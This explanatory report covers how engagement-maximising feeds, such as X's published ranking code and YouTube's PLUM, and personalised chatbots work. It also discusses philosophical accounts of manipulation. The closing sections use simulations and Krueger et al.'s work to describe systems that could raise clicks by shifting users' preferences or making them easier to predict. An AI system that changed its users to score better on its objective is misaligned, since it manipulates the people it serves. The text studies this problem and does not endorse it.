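# Engagement-maximising feeds and AI chatbots with personal data: how they work and what is known about their influence on users

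## How feeds and chatbots personalise, and what counts as influence

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X use recommender systems to fill their feeds. An AI chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. People now ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a friend or a bank. Both recommender systems and chatbots personalise, meaning they change what they show or say according to data about the user.

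Several companies that run large feeds now also run chatbots, and some use what people tell the chatbot to choose what the feed shows them. Critics worry about privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. They also worry about manipulation, because a company with data from both might steer people in ways they would reject if they understood what was happening. The evidence on how much feeds and chatbots change what people think and do is uneven.

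### What a recommender system does

The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and involves no prediction. Researchers usually use it as the comparison for other feeds. Most large platforms have moved far from this design, a change that Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces in his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Early feeds showed only posts from accounts the user subscribed to. Reshares then let posts spread from friend to friend. On TikTok's "For You" page, whom a user follows hardly matters, and predictions of engagement determine what appears.

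Engagement means measurable actions on a platform, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by how much engagement each item will probably get from the user. A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each one. The system combines these estimates into a score, sorts the candidates by it, and makes some adjustments, for instance so that one frequent poster does not fill the screen.

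The estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they engaged with the same things. Age and location help when an account is new but soon lose their importance as records of behaviour accumulate. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of what appears, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Patterns in these records can act as proxies for facts the user never supplied. Some Black Netflix users complained that the service showed them film thumbnails with minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask about race, but viewing history alone can produce that result.

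Predictions about any single post are poor, though. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The systems are better at finding posts that many people, or a particular niche, will respond to. Narayanan notes that the ranking software just looks for patterns in the data, while platforms' behavioural experts are useful for designing the apps. Engineers do not write psychological tricks into the ranking. The R Street Institute (2025), an American think tank, still describes each platform as applying its own definition of relevance, using engagement data and user behaviour.

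### Why platforms want engagement

Most of these platforms are free to use and make their money from advertising. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from adverts between April and June 2026. It showed 14% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each on average, which together account for the 27% rise in its advertising income. The more time people spend in an app, the more adverts it can show them. Meta lists its ability to "retain or increase users and engagement levels" among the risks it describes to investors. The list also includes its practice of prioritising engagement and user experience over short-term financial results, so the company at least presents engagement as a long-term interest as well as a source of immediate advertising sales.

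Platforms also optimise for engagement because they can measure it within seconds for every item they show. Their managers may want revenue, users who come back next year, or perhaps a healthier public debate, but nobody can measure what a single video contributes to those goals. The software therefore uses engagement as a proxy when it chooses the next video. Optimising for a proxy can have unwanted effects. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread, and in 2012 the company switched to ranking by expected watch time.

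Stated preferences are what people say they want, while revealed preferences are what their behaviour seems to show they want. Engagement-based ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences, which can differ from stated ones. For example, someone may watch videos until one in the morning and say the next day that they wish they had stopped earlier.

### How a chatbot gets information about a user

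A chatbot runs on a language model, software that has learned from a huge body of text to produce fitting replies. Everybody generally gets the same model. The chatbot's software gives the model personal information as extra text along with the user's message.

Some of that text is the current conversation. More can come from chatbot memory, the notes or summaries a chatbot keeps about a user and uses in later conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also mentions pages where users describe themselves, such as ChatGPT's "custom instructions", and data from other companies' apps that a user has linked.

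The method of personalising a chatbot can be very simple. In one arm of that study, a program summarised each participant's conversations at the end of the day, and the chatbot received the summary with its instructions the next day. In another, a language model turned each participant's questionnaire answers into a short description, so a score of 4 out of 5 became a phrase like "often stays on task".

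### One evening, two records

Denise, an invented user, is 41 and works at the front desk of a dental practice in Ohio. At half past nine she opens a short-video app and stays for an hour. At the rates in Narayanan's calculation, she gets through about 360 videos and skips half of them. She likes a clip of a dog. She twice plays a video of a woman explaining how she cleared her credit-card debt, and opens the comments under another about rising rents. She also watches all of a video in which a man promises extra income from home, without pressing anything.

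At 11:40 p.m. she opens a chatbot. She writes that the practice has cut her hours, that she owes $3,400 on two credit cards, and that her husband knows about only one of them. She asks whether she should take out a loan at 34% interest to pay off both. The chatbot asks about her income, and she tells it.

By the time she goes to bed, the two services hold the following:

- The video app has viewing data, the record of what a user was shown, watched, skipped and reacted to. It covers some 360 videos, with the seconds she spent on each, the replay, the like and the opened comments, along with her device and rough location.
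- The chatbot has a chat history, the record of what a user and a chatbot have said to each other. It contains the debt, the lost hours, the secret and the loan, in her own words.
- If memory is on, the chatbot may also have a one-line note that she has money trouble and is considering a loan. The model may receive that note next week, when she asks for a recipe.

Denise's viewing data shows a pattern she shares with other people who replay videos about debt. Some of them are merely curious, so the pattern doesn't establish that she is in debt. Her chat history records that she is in debt and what she is hiding. Whether one company may combine the two depends on its policies and the law where she lives.

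### Persuasion, preference shift and manipulation

Experimenters use "persuasion" broadly to mean changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Philosophers often define it more narrowly. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate, and contrasts it with coercion, which narrows a person's options until only one makes sense.

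A preference shift is a change, caused by the system's choices, in what a user wants or responds to. It is hard to tell whether the system caused a change. If Denise watches more debt videos in June than she did in March, the feed may have increased her interest, or she may have less money. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are for the better, as when a news feed keeps its reader informed. Measuring a preference shift therefore requires estimating the "natural shift", roughly how the person would have changed without a recommender system.

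A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this definition.

Perhaps the most natural idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised March 2026) gives as a pure case a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without any thought, but expresses doubt that such adverts work. Very little in a feed would count as manipulation by that standard. Denise, for example, understands the video about extra income and keeps watching. A looser definition counts any influence that works by something other than reasons. A feed ranked by watch time would then manipulate people constantly, but so would a man who wears a good suit to an interview, and few people would call him a manipulator.

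Other accounts define manipulation as exploiting weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that a manipulator tries to influence someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Feeds fit this better. Carroll and colleagues describe how a system built to maximise engagement might steer people into a very long video series, because people are reluctant to stop after spending hours on it. Denise's weakness is her fear about money late at night. If people who use the feed as she does keep watching videos about easy income, the ranking will serve her more of them, whether or not the advice is good. But Rudinow's definition requires the manipulator to be trying to influence someone, and a ranking model has no concept of a weakness to target.

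The covert-influence account has had the most effect on debates about technology. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. One of their examples is a bank that aims adverts for high-interest loans at the financially desperate, as in Denise's situation. The influence there is intentional because somebody at the bank has chosen the target. An ordinary ranked feed is probably covert, since hardly any user could find out why a given video appeared, but it does not meet the requirement that the influence be intentional.

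Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's ranking favours emotional posts. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away angrier at the media and the left. She seems manipulated, though she can see how it works. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, targets could end it just by noticing it. He thinks this puts the burden on victims and steers policy towards educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and similar tactics are attempts at manipulation that the manipulator failed to hide. Marianne's case is hard to explain this way, because the influence worked on her.

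Klenk proposes that manipulators want a certain result and do not care whether their method reveals to the target any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he later preferred "indifference" because "careless" suggested a lazy person, and many manipulators plan with great care. The description closely fits engagement-based ranking, which selects whatever holds attention, regardless of whether Denise has any reason to go on watching. But the definition is broad. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate small children in this sense, often properly, so calling a feed manipulative in his sense is not in itself a criticism.

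A feed may cost Denise sleep without anyone at the company intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out variations of an app and keeps the ones that raise engagement. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention, and another is that it does, so the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. A third is to call the influence "manipulation-like", and a fourth is to blame the designers for not taking enough care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could impute intention from the purpose of the designers or the product, or from effects that somebody should have foreseen, much as in negligence. Its example is a user who stays on a platform when they do not want to.

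An engagement-ranked feed counts as manipulation on Klenk's account if the system or the company behind it can be said to have an aim. It counts on the weakness and covert-influence accounts only if the feed exploits a weakness and foreseeable effects can substitute for intention. It hardly ever counts on the strict reading of "bypassing reason". Experiments can help show whether a feed or chatbot exploits weaknesses, but not which definition of manipulation to use.

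### Reading the numbers

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers do to them. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier sessions, or one that received the questionnaire portrait. Several attitudes changed over the five days mainly because people kept using the chatbot. Without the group that had no personalisation, researchers might have attributed those changes to personalisation.

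Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by a tenth of its earlier level.

Effects measured on different scales can be compared by expressing them in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how much values vary. Many studies of feeds measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. If the SD of that difference is 20 points on a 100-point scale, a change of 2 points is 0.1 SD, which is a small effect. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 SD. An experiment of that size can easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD, so a null result would not rule one out.

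A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For example, if a study estimates a change of 2 points with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5, the data are compatible with no change and with a change more than twice the estimate. The 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

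### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence shows every step from how a feed ranks posts to whether it changes a user's mind. When Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, it withheld the trained models and the user data because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not use the code to learn why a particular tweet had reached a particular person, as Narayanan wrote in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

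| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | Which actions a ranking system rewards | What a given user saw, or what it did to them |
| Theory and simulation | How an engagement objective could reward changing the user | Whether a real platform does this |
| Audits of live feeds | What the ranking promotes, compared with another ordering | Whether those posts changed anyone's mind |
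| Field experiments on feeds | The average effect of changing a feed for weeks or months | Effects over many years, or on a whole society |
| Company policies | What a company allows itself to do with chats and viewing data | What its systems do in practice |
| Experiments with chatbots | Whether a conversation, or personal data in it, shifts opinions and choices under test conditions | How often this happens in ordinary use |
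| Internal documents and legal records | What staff knew and decided, and what courts and regulators concluded | How typical the surviving documents are |

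## What published code shows about how a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its feed's code in any detail, so this section is mostly about X. Its default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't, and orders them by predicted engagement.

### X's code releases

Twitter published the first version in March 2023 without its trained models. The release also lacked key parameters, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. A separate file did list how much each kind of engagement counted, and a like counted half as much as a retweet. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the original poster reacted to the reply, according to an audit of X's code by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two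 researchers at the University of St. Gallen.

In January 2026 X started again, publishing a rewritten system in a new public code repository. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A large update came in mid-May. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the update referred by name to more than sixty values, including the weights for likes and reports, but left out the file that held them. Outsiders could see that X added up predictions, but not how much each one counted.

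X published the numbers on 13 August, along with many of the filters and the code it uses to train and run its ranking model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the new codebase is 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves.

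### Gathering candidates

Suppose Denise, the dental receptionist, also uses X. When she opens it, the system first collects information about her. *x algorithm*, a copy of the project's own description from May, lists the topics she follows, the accounts that follow her back, her IP address and the posts X has already shown her.

Several components then look for posts at the same time. Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of X. Phoenix turns the user and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that fit her best. SimClusters also finds posts from accounts she doesn't follow, by comparing her interests with each post's audience. In X's older code, it sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities.

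Denise's list of numbers combines a lasting profile with her recent activity. If she starts replying to posts about rent, the candidate posts will change, but her lasting profile will still affect them. This detail comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code by a blogger who read it with the help of AI.

The search brings in a few thousand posts. Before scoring them, the system removes duplicates, posts Denise has already seen, posts by people she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, writes that the system also removes posts more than 48 hours old. According to the blog's interpretation, the age limit varies with where the post came from.

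### Predicting each action

For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates how likely Denise is to like, reply to, repost, quote or report it, send it to someone, copy its link, follow or mute its author, and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty such predictions. A few are amounts rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds she will spend looking at the post.

Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots, and X based its design on that of its own chatbot model, Grok. It learns from past reactions, so if people like Denise answer angry posts about landlords, it predicts a higher probability of a reply to such posts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), an expert comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk doesn't need to have his politics programmed into the feed, because the model has learned that anger keeps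 people on the platform. This is plausible, but the code alone can't confirm it, because learned patterns are stored in the trained model, not in the program that trains it.

Phoenix scores each post independently of the others. A post about rent gets the same score whether the other posts being scored are holiday photos or also about rent. This lets X store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them, so refreshing the feed straight away often brings back much the same posts.

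### From predictions to a score

X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take the first action on this post, w₁ is the weight for that action, and so on through the list. The weights are the same for everyone, and the probabilities are personal. These are the main weights from the August release:

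| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share the post | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting | 5 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in another way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
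| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Antipov gives all of these weights except the one for viewing time, which comes from the blog. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the same figures for likes, reposts, follows, replies, quotes, direct messages and copied links, citing a Business Insider reporter who took them from the code.

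The formula weights the chance that a particular user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. On average, the chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. So even though the weight on reports is 468 times as large, the report term for an average post takes away less than half of what the like term adds. Without a very large weight, reports would hardly affect the score. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and on 14 August X's developers added a note to the code explaining the mistake.

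The same caution applies to the positive weights, which the developers say partly compensate for how often people take each action. A large weight may mean that X values the action, that people rarely take it, or both, and the published figures don't separate the two. A copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, but if Denise has a 1 in 2,000 chance of copying a link, that prediction adds only 0.01 to the score, as much as a 1 in 50 chance of a like. Hutchinson's description of the system as focused mainly on driving shares relies on the difference in weights, which doesn't account for how likely each action is.

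X's developers also say that a group of users can't bury a post just by reporting it. A report mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave like the person reporting, and it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. Reporting a post opened from a link in a group chat should therefore have little effect on its ranking. Mass reports could still affect a post through moderation, which runs on separate code.

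X has always given replies more weight than likes, though the difference has shrunk, from 27 times as much in 2023 to 10 times in August 2026. X also already penalised posts heavily for negative feedback in 2023. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on that year's release, Narayanan welcomed these penalties because they let users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want, but he thought platforms should offer clearer controls.

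### A worked example

Two posts are candidates for a place near the top of Denise's feed. She follows both authors, and neither post is a reply or repost. Post A is a friend's photograph of a finished kitchen. Post B is an angry post about landlords that accuses anyone who disagrees of being paid to do so. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and for simplicity every prediction not listed is zero.

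| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: adds | B: probability | B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.05 | 0.2500 |
| Quote | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0500 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.002 | −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | 0.0002 | −0.0468 |
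| **Score** | | | **0.079** | | **0.192** |

Denise is more than three times as likely to like the kitchen post as the angry one. She is four times as likely to press "not interested" on the angry post and ten times as likely to report it. The angry post still scores much higher, because she has a 1 in 20 chance of replying to it. The formula can't distinguish a thank-you from an insult unless the difference affects another prediction.

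Small differences in the predicted chance of a rare action can change the order of the posts. If the predicted chance that Denise reports post B rises from 2 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000, B's score falls to 0.075, just below the kitchen post's. A model that slightly underestimates how often people report such posts would put B first when it should come second.

The August code also has a bonus for people who follow each other, which raises the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20. If Denise's friend with the kitchen follows her back but the angry author doesn't, post A's score rises to 0.229 and overtakes B's, which is 0.192. The chance that she replies to her friend is still only 1 in 100. The bonus affects only the reply term, so it adds little to the score of a friend's post that she is unlikely to answer.

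These weights therefore don't automatically favour angry posts. An angry post gains if it draws enough replies and quotes to outweigh the added risk of annoying users, and whether that happens depends on how users behave. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes one attempt to measure what the feed promotes.

### Adjusting the scores

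X adjusts posts' scores in several ways before choosing which posts to show. If the negative terms in a post's score outweigh the positive ones, X rescales the score to a narrow band just above zero. These posts keep their order relative to each other but rank below all the others.

New and little-known authors can get a boost. In the August version, X could lift one recent post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Without such a rule, a post that few people had seen might never get the reactions it needed to spread.

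When a list contains several posts by the same author, X also lowers the score of each one after the first. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by the same author higher in the list. If post B were third among its author's posts, its score would drop from 0.192 to 0.084, still slightly above the kitchen post's score. In fourth place, it would drop to 0.066, below the kitchen post's score.

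Posts by strangers lose a quarter of their score. So do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows, so the worked example uses original posts. A stranger's angry post with B's probabilities would score 0.144 and still rank above her friend's kitchen post, unless the friend also had the mutual-follow bonus.

Finally, X rearranges roughly the top 150 posts to reduce the number of similar ones. It accepts a lower total score to get more variety. The setting that balances the two is 0.65, where 1 would mean that only the score mattered. The system then picks 50 posts.

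### Filtering and mixing in adverts

About 35 of the 50 posts reach Denise's screen. The other 15 are spares, because separate safety checks remove some posts after the ranking. The checks can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, based partly on labels that X's systems attach to posts and accounts, such as spam, violent images or impersonation.

Posts by strangers go through 26 more checks than posts by accounts the user follows. One of the extra checks uses a label from a spam detector that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though it will sometimes flag innocent posts. X accepts that error when recommending posts by strangers, but doesn't use the label to hide posts from the author's followers. An author's followers can therefore keep responding after the author's posts stop reaching new readers. Antipov thinks this explains many complaints that X has secretly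 hidden users' posts.

In its last step, the default program sorts the ranked posts into those that are safe for advertisers and those that aren't, then arranges the feed so that adverts appear only next to compatible posts. This can also move ordinary posts, so Denise may not see them in order of score. The program puts a box suggesting accounts to follow in the sixth slot and any survey in the twelfth.

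### Changes since August

In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan warned that platforms often adjust their weights, and X has done so several times since August. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further ranking changes on 20 October. The most recent weights come from Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude. Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, posted after 24 November, gives 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". By Mick's record, the "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August and passed through three intermediate values before reaching −55.72. The penalties for blocks, mutes and reports had not changed.

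If the weights for replies, quotes and reposts also haven't changed since August, the kitchen post would now score about 0.093 and the angry post about 0.173. The angry post would still rank higher, but its lead would shrink from 0.113 to 0.080.

X has also started to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the description in its code, replies no longer count towards the score of a post with the reply label. Mick found that the feed now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but that the public code leaves out the last switch controlling their effect. Mick guesses that it is on. If so, a post that asks for replies could lose the term that put post B on top, though a post that makes people angry without asking for replies might not get the label.

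### How YouTube turns videos into tokens

X's ranking model takes a history of actions as input. YouTube has gone further and adapted a language model to process what a person has watched alongside ordinary text. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper by engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind, describes the system and reports that it is in use for both long and short videos. The system finds candidate videos, which is the first step in the pipeline.

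A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Billions of videos can't each have their own token, so PLUM gives every video a semantic ID, a short series of codes based on its content. The codes go from broad to narrow, much like a library shelf mark.

Other models first turn features of a video, such as its text, pictures and sound, into lists of numbers, which PLUM combines into a single list. It then finds the closest match in a codebook of 2,048 reference lists and records that entry's number as the video's first code. It subtracts the entry from the video's list and matches the remainder against a second codebook of 1,024 entries, then repeats this with a third of 512, and so on. The first three levels alone allow about a billion combinations. Two videos about clearing credit-card debt will probably share their first code and differ in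 a later one.

The codes depend on viewing habits as well as content, because PLUM's training makes the codes of two videos more similar if the same people often watch both, and less similar if they don't. If people who watch videos about debt also watch promises of easy income from home, the two kinds of video may get similar codes, even though one gives budgeting advice and the other may be a scam.

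He and colleagues then add the codes to the vocabulary of an existing language model and train it further on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples are watch histories. Each entry lists the video's codes, the channel's name, how much of the video the person watched, for how long, and how many hours ago. The other half link the codes to words, for instance by pairing a video's codes with its title or topics. After this training, the model can continue a series of videos much as an ordinary language model continues a sentence.

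A last round of training teaches the model which videos people go on to click. Engineers designed a formula by hand that gives each click a reward, and clicks with higher rewards appear more often in the training data. He et al. say the reward should align with the user's experience. It could favour clicks that led to satisfied viewing over clicks on a misleading thumbnail, but that depends on what goes into the formula.

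To make recommendations, the model reads the person's recent history and current situation and writes out the codes of likely next videos, keeping several promising series of codes at once. Fewer than 5% of the series it produces match no real video. According to He and colleagues, the model is substantially better at finding candidates than YouTube's previous system, which stored a separate list of numbers for each video. The core of the new network is 100 times larger but takes about as much computation to train, because it learns from fewer examples. These gains are in predicting what people will choose, and they don't show that people were glad they chose it.

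PLUM's input can include ordinary text, so in principle a sentence about a user from a search, a profile or a chat could be added beside the watch history. The paper is about watch histories, not chats, but the format removes a technical obstacle to combining them. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that his company is also merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its adverts.

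### What the code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer published the most thorough check of X's code in November 2026. They studied the September 2025 version of the older repository, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They also checked whether the current program used each part, and found that 36 apparent gaps belonged to code from 2023 that no longer ran.

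Researchers found 13 points where X's published code needs something X had not released in order to work. For example, the code set all 30 ranking weights to 0.0, and the real values came from elsewhere. The model that predicted engagement was an outside service. Grok attached labels such as "spam" and "low quality" to posts, but the code contained neither Grok's instructions nor a definition of the labels.

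Two of Bekavac and Mayer's findings show how much can depend on what is missing from the release. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts by users who paid for a blue checkmark, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies that rule, but its ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input. The model could raise or lower a paying user's posts, and nobody outside X can tell which. Grok can also label a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict it. However, the code includes a function that records how many posts of each kind a user has seen. It is off by default, and the release does not include the setting X uses.

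The audit did not cover the 2026 repository, so its list of 13 gaps can't simply be carried over. Set beside what X published in August, its main categories look like this:

| Missing from the older release | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Real values of the ranking weights | Published, and X has changed them since |
| The ranking model | Design and training code published, but not the trained model X uses |
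| Instructions behind AI-generated labels | Still missing |
| Settings that turn features on or off | Many published, but at least one switch for the new reply labels is missing |

According to *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August release, X also withheld the code for the auction that chooses adverts and the code that assembles a user's history of actions. It put the placeholder 9.99 in place of several of the thresholds for judging how serious a violation is.

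The largest gap in the published code is the missing trained model. The weights show how X uses a 1 in 20 chance that Denise will reply, but not why Phoenix predicted that chance. Coleman is right that outsiders can run the ranker, using artificial data and small versions that X supplies. These can show how the parts fit together, but they can't reproduce Denise's feed or show whether the real model favours anger, paying users or one political side.

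There is also no proof that X runs the code it has published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to release the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. Bekavac and Mayer want X to date its releases to match the live system and to publish the settings in use. They also suggest that researchers request the missing parts under the European Union's platform law. Researchers would also need the stored labels for posts that Grok has labelled, because running the same language model on the same post again can give a different result.

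## Why an engagement objective can reward changing the user

X's published weights show which reactions its ranking rewards, but not whether a system that collects those reactions serves the user, or whether it could collect more of them by changing the user. Researchers have studied both questions mainly with mathematical models and simulated users.

### When people act on impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines how a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can still go wrong by relying on revealed preferences, which means inferring what users want from what they choose. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine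 if it had held salad.

Their model divides a person into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, the impulsive side may go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for how long impulse is likely to keep the person there. Four quantities describe a visit:

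- v is the average value of a video to the reflective side.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do with the time.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each video that the person still gets something out of watching more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that a video draws the person on to the next one by impulse.

When Denise opens her video app, she at first gets something from watching. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but impulse may keep her there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

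expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten videos on average. These invented numbers give the following results as the videos become more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to Denise |
|---|---|---|
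| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only viewing would raise p to five sixths, where Denise watches 50% more than she wants and gains nothing from the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any starting values if the platform changes only moreishness. If moreishness rises slightly past that point, the user quits abruptly, after a long period in which the platform's figures kept improving.

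Better videos also make visits longer, so engagement and benefit can rise together. The platform can't tell from the length of visits alone whether its videos are better or just more moreish. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos holds people who needed only a short one. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. The model therefore gives a reason not to rely on engagement for some kinds of content, but it doesn't establish how much of a real feed is moreish. It also treats only the user's reflective preferences as real, which someone who enjoys an unplanned hour of dog videos might dispute.

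### Looking ten posts ahead

In that model, Denise's tastes stay the same whatever she watches. If a feed can change what she responds to, a system that plans ahead may be rewarded for changing it.

Suppose a feed chooses ten posts for a user, one after another, and each can be calm or provocative. She clicks on calm posts 30% of the time, however many she sees. She clicks on provocative posts 20% of the time at first, but each one she sees raises that chance by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 50%.

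| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Provocative | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.95 |

A system that maximises only the chance of the next click shows Denise a calm post, because she has a 30% chance of clicking on it and a 20% chance of clicking on a provocative one. Calm posts don't change her, so the system makes the same choice all ten times. A system that maximises total clicks over the ten posts shows her provocative ones, even without an instruction to make her angrier. It gets slightly fewer clicks on the first two posts but 32% more overall, and by the end Denise clicks on half of the provocative posts. The two totals are equal after five posts, so changing Denise increases total clicks only over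 six or more posts.

A system that looks only one step ahead protects users less than it seems to, because it will continue a change that it had no incentive to start. If Denise happens to see three provocative posts for some other reason, perhaps because the company is trying out new content, her chance of clicking on the next one is 35%. The short-sighted system will then choose provocative posts too.

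### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether engineers can rely on a system's short-sightedness to keep it from changing its users. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, and they suspected that seemingly harmless changes to the training could make the system start acting on it.

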